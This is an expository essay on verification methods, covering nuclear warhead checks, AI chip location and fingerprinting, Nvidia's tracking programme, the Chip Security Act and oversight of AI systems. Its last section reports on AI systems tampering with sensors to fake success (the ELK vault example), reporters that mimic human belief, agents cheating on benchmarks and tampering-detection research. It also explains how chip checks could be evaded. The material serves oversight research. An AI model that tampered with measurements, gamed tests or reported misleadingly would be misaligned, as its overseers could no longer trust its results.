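Fixed cameras are cheaper to operate. They would send encrypted video directly to the auditor, and each would be in view of at least one other, so that nobody could tamper with one unseen. A laser scanner could also monitor the area, so a cheat would have to deceive two different systems. But a camera is best at showing that nothing has moved since it was installed, and the auditor would see an undisturbed warehouse even if the replicas were already on the shelves by then.

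In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor can ask the employee to open a particular rack, find a serial number or hold up a code. These requests make it hard to substitute a recording, and probably harder to use AI-generated video. However, a code shows only that the video is live, not which building it comes from. The auditor also relies on the employee to perform any test of the equipment.

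Random return requests would let officials inspect chips without visiting the sites where they are kept. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there could examine each chip with their own equipment, away from anyone who might interfere.

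Inspections should cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. BIS could also lend the owner a replacement while it examines the original.

The deadline is less convincing because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours, so a well-organised smuggler might at least occasionally get a chip back in time. Doing it repeatedly would be expensive and risky. If 1% of a large fleet is missing and can't be brought back, 30 requests have about a 26% chance of finding a missing chip, rising to 97% with 30 requests a month for a year.

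BIS doesn't yet have the register this requires. Its existing records cover what exporters have shipped in total, not what is at each site today. Most buyers don't have to keep inventory logs, but approved data centres do, and those centres report twice a year. Even without exact records, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner bought, which may be why the alleged smugglers needed false leases.

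Inspecting declared sites also can't reveal undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. They recommend combining methods, for example by estimating the location of chips already in operation from how quickly they reply, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

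### Comparing warheads without seeing the design

Sometimes the inspector isn't allowed to look at the object. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that they are real, but a detailed measurement would reveal how to build one. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the inspector that two objects are the same and reveal nothing else.

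The method uses detectors in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so it needs no electronics that either side could tamper with:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, such as one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile.
2. In private, the host measures how many neutrons pass through such a warhead to each detector. The host then preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring the total up to an agreed number, N.
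3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which object.
4. The host sends a beam of neutrons through each object onto its detectors, and both sides count the bubbles.

If the object matches the preload, every detector shows N bubbles, apart from random variation. This is what the inspector would have seen with no preload and no object, so the result reveals nothing about the design.

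For example, suppose N is 1,200 and the reference lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in one detector. The host preloads that detector with 700. If the object under test produces 650 bubbles, the total is 1,350. Random variation is about √1,200, or 35 bubbles, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

A dishonest host could prepare a preload that matches a fake. The random choice in step 3 defends against this, because the fake's preload may be paired with the real warhead. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

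More generally, if there are n objects including the reference, and a mismatch goes unnoticed with probability β, the host's chance of escaping one round is at most

1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

The first term is the chance that the inspector happens to match every preload with the right object. With ten objects and β = 0.1, the total is 0.19, and three independent rounds would reduce it to under 1%.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures, for an N of 1,191. When the arrangement matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around N, as expected.

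They then tried four false arrangements. Swapping the cubes from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube all gave clear differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. The result had a P value of 0.013, so inspectors who rejected every object with a deviation at least that large would wrongly reject about 13 of every 1,000 genuine objects. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeated testing or a stricter criterion for such cases.

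The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment with slower neutrons, which can also distinguish isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass). The host hides the object's details by placing a secret filter in the beam, so inspectors can infer at most the mass and isotopes of the object and filter combined.

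In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal. They liked that the inspector chooses the detectors late, an idea that could be useful with other kinds of measurement. But they pointed out that the test shows only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted reference they could all be identical empty containers. Somebody has to establish by other means that the reference is a warhead and then guard it between inspections, which is the enrolment problem again.

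Mistakes are also more serious than in ordinary cryptography, where repeating a test takes seconds. Each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. Any result that isn't flat reveals something about the preload and therefore about the warhead. If a genuine warhead is slightly out of position, its edges could appear in the bubble counts. In the worst case, where the beam never comes on, the inspector sees the whole preload.

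### A radio fingerprint of a room

Once inspectors have accepted the objects in a room, they need to know that nobody removes them later. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns the whole room into a PUF, so an inspector has to visit only once. Like the radio system that detects needles in a server case, the system measures how walls and objects reflect radio waves. It adds 20 small motorized mirrors, whose positions are the challenge.

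At the setup visit, the inspector installs the equipment, seals the room and records the room's responses to many secret combinations of mirror positions. Afterwards, the inspector sends these combinations at short intervals, perhaps a minute apart, and the host has to return the room's responses promptly. The inspector uses each secret combination only once, but can mix in combinations with unknown responses because the host can't tell which responses were recorded. If every query used a recorded combination, the inspector would need about 526,000 of them to send one a minute for a year. Recording the responses at 0.4 seconds each would take about 58 hours.

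Tobisch and colleagues built a version in a six-metre-long steel container holding empty steel drums. Over four weeks, repeated responses to the same challenge stayed much closer together than responses to different challenges. Moving one drum by about 1 mm changed the response by more than three standard deviations from the normal long-term error, and moving it by 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it. An inspector might need a looser limit, because three standard deviations would cause about two false alarms a day at one query a minute if the errors followed a bell curve.

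A host who wanted to empty the room would first need a way to predict its responses. The host could not measure them all, because the 20 mirrors have at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, distinguishable combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, the measurements would take about 15 billion years.

Machine learning is a more serious threat. Tobisch and colleagues trained several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million responses. With about a million examples, their best neural network couldn't deceive the inspector when there were 16 or more mirrors. They estimated from the rate at which its errors fell that an attacker would need about 3 million examples for 16 mirrors (roughly two weeks of continuous measurement) and 11 million for 20 (roughly eight weeks).

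Eight weeks is short for a warhead store that may stay closed for years. The host has the equipment on site, and even the inspector's queries supply training data. The estimate is an extrapolation, and a better model could need less data. Adding mirrors would help because an attacker would need more data, but nobody has yet shown how many mirrors would protect a room for ten years.

Tobisch and colleagues mention data centres as a possible use. A sealed store of boxed servers would be easier to monitor than a working data centre, where technicians change the radio echoes each time they come and go or replace faulty chips. Even in a sealed store, replicas already in the boxes at the setup visit would pass every later check.

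## Verifying where AI chips are and which machine is answering

An AI chip in use has a secret key and usually a network connection, so an inspector can query it from another country, which isn't possible with a warhead or a bag of nickel. US officials and legislators want to use chips' response times to find out whether a chip sold to Singapore or Malaysia has ended up in China.

### From a timed reply to a circle on the map

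The timing relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. The method is distance bounding over hundreds of kilometres instead of a few metres:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a list of the matching public keys and serial numbers. A register records where each chip is supposed to be.
2. A landmark server near that place sends the chip a fresh random challenge and starts a clock.
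3. The chip signs the challenge and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates how far a signal could have travelled in that time. This gives a circle on the map, with the server at the centre and the chip somewhere inside.
5. Other landmark servers repeat the check. The chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to imitate. A timed reply also gives away less than GPS would, since it doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

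Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore and a landmark server is in the same city. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a correct reply in less time rules out China. A round trip within one city normally takes far less than that, which leaves time for the chip to sign the challenge.

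A slow reply is harder to interpret because whoever controls the chip's network connection can add delay. Delay makes the circles larger, so if the verifier checks only whether the registered site is inside every circle, a chip anywhere in the world can pass if its owner slows the replies enough. The verifier therefore has to set a maximum reply time and treat a slower chip as unverified. Repeating the challenge makes it less likely that a busy network will cause an honest chip to fail. If traffic independently delays half of all honest replies beyond the limit, ten in a row will be late only about once in a thousand times.

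### Locating rented chips

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a trial of this kind of location check on rented graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Alpay and Alpay used the speed of light in fibre to convert the shortest round-trip time from each landmark into a radius. For the last two runs below, their landmarks were probes in RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published positions. The probe nearest to a rented Nvidia B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km.

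| Run | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The results depend mainly on how close the nearest landmark is. In the Sofia run, the check couldn't rule out Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. The false locations listed for that run, such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York, were also easy tests. A border would be a harder one, since a 79 km circle would cover both Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the water. This may not matter much for export controls, because the usual question is whether the chip is in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

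The 79 km limit applies to ordinary fibre. If an adversary might have a faster radio link, the safe radius is about 118 km.

A landmark needs a reliable enrolment record too. In the B200 run, 169 probes replied, but one reported a time that was physically impossible from its registered position. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it disagreed with the others. This works as long as most of the landmarks are honest and correctly registered.

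The larger gap in the experiment is that the chip itself didn't send the timed replies. The probes contacted an open network port on the rented machine, and the researchers measured the GPU separately. Their certificate contains hashes of both measurements. The hashes can show that nobody changed the record later, but not that the GPU and the port were in the same building. The study is therefore good evidence that timing can locate a machine on the internet, but weaker evidence that it can locate the chip.

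### Weaknesses, silence and cost

Avellar and Grunewald list two ways to deceive a landmark check besides adding delay. Someone could use unusually fast lines to make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is. This works against a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not against one who uses the speed of light as the limit. Someone who gains control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register that ties each chip to a site, and many landmark servers near the countries where smuggling is most likely.

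The check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. Until then the chip can't answer, so the check can't detect a diversion during shipping or storage. In the Super Micro case, dummy servers allegedly took the place of real ones that were supposed to be in storage, where a landmark server would have had no response to measure.

The register could set a date by which each exported chip must respond for the first time, so that missing the date would be a reason to inspect. But chips also stop responding when they break. At the 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year. Owners would have to keep broken chips and show them to an inspector, because otherwise they could claim that a missing chip had broken.

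Cost is a smaller obstacle, though estimates have risen. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the chips' firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. For a fleet of a million chips, even the highest server estimate comes to only $12.50 per chip a year, not counting inspectors to follow up the alarms.

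*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It concludes that timed checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It favours timed checks backed by physical inspections over the other methods it compared. It rates timing as more robust than asking owners to send in chips, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective. Neither rating comes from a trial with real smugglers.

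### Why the key has to stay in the chip

The timing shows where the answering device is, but only the signature links that device to the chip in the register. If someone copies the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer every challenge correctly and on time while the chip works in another country. More landmark servers wouldn't help, because the computer is in Singapore.

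*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies this as the weak point of existing proposals. The keys belong to Nvidia's Confidential Computing system, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Nvidia didn't design the system to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the hardware, according to company documentation cited in the paper.

In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered attestation keys using physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the processors' makers, Intel and AMD, say in their security advisories that active physical attacks of this kind are out of scope.

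That position is reasonable for the product's original purpose. A company that rents a server wants protection from malicious software and curious administrators, and it relies on the cloud operator to keep intruders out of the building. But a smuggler owns the server and can work on it undisturbed for months. The vendors haven't promised to protect a key in those conditions, so a verifier shouldn't assume the key is safe.

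If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to extract a key from every chip that should still appear to be in Singapore. This could make a large diversion slow and risky, since a failed attempt may damage an expensive chip. Nobody has published the cost of extracting a key from one of the latest GPUs, so it is unclear how much this would deter smugglers.

### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues accept that physical attacks are possible and ask for evidence that the server is in a building where nobody is likely to carry them out. Their scheme protects a confidential virtual machine, a rented software computer running inside a TEE. The TEE signs a report of the software the virtual machine started. A TPM with a certificate from the data-centre operator signs a second report.

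The two reports share some measurements, so the verifier can compare them. But a match doesn't prove that both came from the same machine, because two machines can start identical software. In a version of the cuckoo attack, an attacker could run the virtual machine on a server at home and obtain the TPM report from an honest machine in a data centre.

To prevent it, the reports have to refer to each other. When the customer rents a whole physical server, the scheme does this in three steps:

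1. As the server starts, the processor records hashes of the host's software in the TPM.
2. The TPM makes a signing key available only if those hashes match the approved software.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its own TEE report.

Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that this combination behaves like an ideal TEE that can attest to its own location, even if an attacker controls the host's software. They built it on servers with Intel processors in Google's cloud. AMD's processors don't yet provide all the measurements the scheme needs.

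A verifier who accepts the proof learns that the virtual machine is running on a server the operator has certified as its own. "Location" means the operator's premises, and the proof includes no coordinates or timing. The verifier has to trust Intel to issue genuine keys, and the operator to certify only machines in its own buildings and to keep attackers away from them. The scheme also assumes nobody tampered with a server before it arrived, and that the operator erases the server's sensitive keys before the server leaves. In the version for ordinary rented virtual machines, the operator also runs the TPM in software, so the link depends more heavily on the operator's honesty.

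The argument for trusting the operator is that a large cloud company would risk losing far more business than it could gain by attacking its own customers' servers. This is plausible for a bank's customers who want to know that the bank's software runs in a reputable data centre, but much less convincing in a smuggling investigation, where the operator may be the suspect. The prototype also covers only the Intel processor, not a GPU installed beside it, so an export inspector would still need a way to link the two.

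### Recognising a GPU by its behaviour

Tee and Happel replace the key with a fingerprint of the chip. Their program makes many small processors on a GPU compete to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed, and the program records that order. The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that changes the details of the race, so a chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed, like a PUF that responds to challenges.

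They rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolment record and tried to identify the other two by finding the most similar record. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

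These are good results for chips of a single model. Alpay and Alpay also reported 100% accuracy with a different fingerprint, but that test covered only two chips, which were different Nvidia products. Their memory measurements may be more useful for checking a chip's model. The V100, H200 and B200 each showed a different pattern of delays, which could reveal a cheap chip labelled as an expensive one.

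The H200 test picks the nearest of 24 records, so it always finds a match, even for a chip that nobody enrolled. A real verifier would need a threshold for rejecting chips that aren't enrolled. Even at 98.8% accuracy, one check of 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200, though asking for the serial number first would help, as it does with paper fingerprints. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

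As with other PUF challenges, the verifier should use each seed only once. Checking a chip once a day for five years would take 1,826 seeds. If the manufacturer measured each seed eight times, as in the experiment, enrolling one chip would take almost 12 hours.

Timing is the most serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to subtract from the reply time to work out the distance. A 1% variation in run time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel through 2,900 km of fibre and back. That is farther than from Singapore to Hainan. An owner who ran the program 1% faster would gain the same margin. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, or running the chip above its normal speed, as one possible way to do this.

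The verifier could instead time a quick signed reply and ask for the slower fingerprint separately. But then a computer in Singapore with a copied key could give the quick reply and pass the fingerprint request to the real chip in another country. Both the timing and the fingerprint would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. To solve this, researchers need a fingerprint that takes much less time or one whose run time varies by far less than 1%. They would also have to show that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers.

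### Nvidia's location software

According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software to locate chips by how long they take to reply to its servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, announcing that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and combines reply times with operating data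 from the servers.

Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A new head of compliance will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia gave no start date for the software requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

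The requirement should help most with customers who want to comply. Someone who buys smuggled chips has no reason to install the software, so Nvidia or the government would have to notice which chips never report and ask the original buyer about them. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, since it would be checking customers who pay it. CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS, the US export control agency, run the landmark servers. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales.

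### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from the law taking effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count, so the bill doesn't necessarily require landmark servers.

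Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, negotiators were considering the proposal together with two other export control bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first indicated support for the three measures on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Negotiators still had to release the final text, which could differ from the committee's version, and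 Congress still had to vote on it. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the department will have until December 2027.

The chip industry's main objection is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

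Supporters reply that companies could choose a method that suits them. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that developers have already demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's software now covers a large fleet, so it is hard to argue that the basic method can't work. But the demonstrations don't show that it would withstand an owner who attacks the hardware, so "untested" still seems fair on that point.

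Nvidia has also campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill can't be read as requiring a mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). For data centres with no outside network connection, it suggests on-site audits as an option.

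Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips are often deep inside complicated systems and their location means little without context. The second point holds even if the tracking works perfectly, because a chip in Singapore can serve a company in China over the internet, and landmark servers wouldn't detect this. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses this kind of remote access.

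Rehman criticises the bill as too weak because "periodic" audits could follow a timetable, giving owners time to move equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections instead. The Super Micro allegations show why this matters, although surprise inspections alone wouldn't have revealed replicas already in place. If Commerce accepts audits as the security mechanism, it also needs to specify what the auditors must test.

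### What international AI agreements would need

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments could first test these checks through export controls and later use them to monitor international agreements on AI. An agreement might, for example, require safety measures for very large training runs. Inspectors would then need to know where the chips capable of such runs are, and diverted chips are hard to trace or recover.

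Alpay and Alpay note that many of these proposals assume a chip can prove its identity with a key built into the hardware. This assumes that the key can't leave the chip. Such proposals also depend on a register that includes every relevant chip, and on landmark servers and key issuers that all parties trust.

These assumptions are harder to defend between governments than between a manufacturer and its customers. The government under inspection might control the data centre, its staff and the national network, and have laboratories that can study a chip for years. The physical attacks that processor makers don't claim to prevent would then be among the main threats. Rezabek and colleagues ask the verifier to trust the data-centre operator, but that operator would have to obey the government under inspection. A government might also object to relying on keys issued by a company in a rival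 country.

Fingerprints would avoid some of these problems. Tee and Happel present theirs as a way to monitor chips internationally without depending on the security of keys. But they plan to enrol chips before sale, and millions are already in use. Inspectors could enrol those in person if they first established what each chip was and where it was installed. They would also need a way to find undeclared chips, including those made in a country's own factories.

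Even a perfect location check wouldn't show what a chip was computing. A declared chip in a declared building could take part in a prohibited training run and still answer every challenge on time. An agreement that limits what chips do would therefore need a second link, between the chip and the work it performs.

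## Overseeing AI systems that act in the physical world

Suppose an AI system runs a cold store full of vaccine. It sets the cooling, opens the doors for deliveries and orders repairs. Its overseer wants to know that the software running the store is the version that passed its safety tests, and that the vaccine has stayed cold. Attestation works well for checking the software, because a program is data and a hash identifies it exactly. To check the vaccine, the overseer has only records, such as temperature logs, photographs and repair invoices, and the AI system can influence much of what they show.

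### Attesting the model

If the software in a TEE is secret, a customer who checks the hash in its signed report learns only that the machine is running something with that hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a way to learn more without seeing the code:

1. A builder program inside a TEE turns the source code into a working program. It signs a certificate that links the hash of the source to the hash of the result.
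2. An auditor program, also in a TEE, tests the same source code. It signs a certificate with the source's hash, the test settings and the results.
3. The machine in use attests to the hash of the program it is running.
4. The customer checks that both certificates name the same source, and that the running program is the one the builder produced.

The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, but the source code stays secret. For a language model, the auditor would test the file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Nothing has to be built, so one certificate could link the hash of the weights to a safety test score. Imamura only sketches this case. The prototype checked a Python script's syntax, scanned it for security flaws and produced a certificate. A similarly named paper, *Attestable Audits* (2025), proposes running AI safety benchmarks in TEEs and notes that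 this still depends on the hardware's makers.

A developer can choose which certificates to show. If a model passes a partly random test one time in five, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and the certificate for that pass would be genuine. Imamura therefore advises customers to prescribe the audit they want. The prescribed settings would also have to fix the random choices, or the developer could repeat the audit until the model passed.

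A flawed test can also inflate a score, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) would sign the inflated score like any other. Poolside, an AI company, reports in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four benchmarks it used for AI agents were open to cheating, because agents could find reference solutions in leaked version histories or on the web. Poolside removed the leaked histories, searched its own runs for cheating and found no significant amount.

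Binding an attestation to an AI model is easier than binding one to a physical object. Two weight files with the same hash are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which copy the auditor tested, whereas a refrigerated vial has no hash to check. A certificate could show that the model scored 97% at running a simulated cold store, but it couldn't show what happened in the real one last night.

### The diamond in the vault

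*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the overseer's problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes video from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video a person would approve of, then carries out the best plan it finds.

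Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video. The video looks the same whether a plan keeps a thief out, lets the thief leave a glass copy, or puts a photograph in front of the lens. The system can come across such a trick by accident in training, without anyone programming it to deceive people. If one attempt in 10,000 happens to produce a good picture through tampering, 50,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one such attempt, and training rewards it like any other success.

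A signing camera would stop the system from replacing the video on its way to the overseer, but not from putting a glass copy or a photograph in front of the camera, just as it wouldn't stop someone from photographing a screen. Suppose 1,000 plans lead to a perfect picture, of which 600 keep the diamond safe, 300 alter the video and 100 change what is in front of the camera. Signing removes the 300, so a random choice from the rest fails 14% of the time instead of 40%. But the system doesn't choose at random. If it also prefers plans that take less effort, and making a glass copy takes less effort than stopping a thief, it will choose the glass copy every time.

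Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might get around them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They would rather use information already inside the predictor, which has to represent a covered lens somewhere in its calculations to predict the resulting video correctly. They propose training another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening.

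People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms and reports that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that the diamond is there. They disagree only where people can't tell what happened, so nobody can supply training answers for those cases. Any human mistakes in the training answers would favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

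### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into an experiment. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. The paper presents four text datasets in which all the measurements sometimes indicate success even though the real result is a failure.

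| Dataset | What matters | What the measurements cover | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Shine, hardness and the vault's printed description | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and its transactions | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
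| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three changes that the condition should trigger | The best method was notably better than the simple ones |
| Function correctness | Whether a program works | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | Simple methods did better than most specialised ones |

In one of the vault programs, a "robber" removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, while other lines of code falsify the shine and the description. Of the harder training programs in which all three measurements indicate a diamond, one in five has no diamond. The researchers chose that ratio, so it doesn't estimate how often real AI systems would tamper.

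A detector could learn from simple cases without tampering and from harder cases for which it wasn't given the true answers. Its score was the probability that it would rate a real success above a fake one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The comparison was a model trained on the true answers. For the vault programs, the paper's text reports that no method came close to that model, but its summary table shows that four did. The score doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an overseer would have to investigate.

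The most intuitive method learns from botched tampering. If the hardness measurement indicates a diamond but the description doesn't, the disagreement suggests tampering. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the traces of such cases inside a language model, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This method gave the best results on the stories. But if a system tampered flawlessly from the start, the detector would have no examples to learn from. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so they didn't test the method on an AI system that had learned to tamper.

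Later work has concentrated on the related aim of noticing when a model produces a normal-looking output for abnormal reasons, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies to the same vault. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors and found that some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They think the technique may be useful when little is at stake. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers can't yet reliably divide a neural network into separate mechanisms, so it is hard to establish that an unusual one was at work.

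These detectors need trusted examples of normal behaviour, which serve as a kind of enrolment record. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of these examples contained the trigger the detector was meant to catch. This is encouraging because an overseer can rarely be sure that every example is clean.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, and concludes that accurate prediction doesn't show that these systems are safe. An error in an observation can lead to an unsafe decision and persist through later updates. In the vault, the predictor can predict the video exactly even when the diamond is gone.

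### The case for proofs and secured hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose hardware that runs only programs with a mathematical proof of safety. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. Sensitive machines, such as DNA synthesisers, would likewise run only jobs that came with a safety proof. If someone tampered with the hardware, it would erase its keys.

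Safety proofs are attractive because even a far more intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that such proofs are the only path to guaranteed control. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This inference holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. If the description is incomplete, a safety property that holds for the real machine may have no proof because the axioms omit a fact needed to prove it.

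They acknowledge that someone might hack a single camera, and they list "provably valid sensors" among the problems still to solve. They suggest checking several sensors for consistency. They also give the example of AI hardware that works only in permitted places, but it relies on a GPS module, which can report a false location if it receives imitation signals.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are more explicit about what the proof depends on. Their approach has three parts:

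- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the cold store, the world model would include how quickly the room warms when a door opens, and the specification might require 2 °C to 8 °C. The resulting guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

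(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and one step a minute, the guarantee is 94% for an hour but only 24% for a day. A 99% guarantee for a day would require an ε of about seven in a million.

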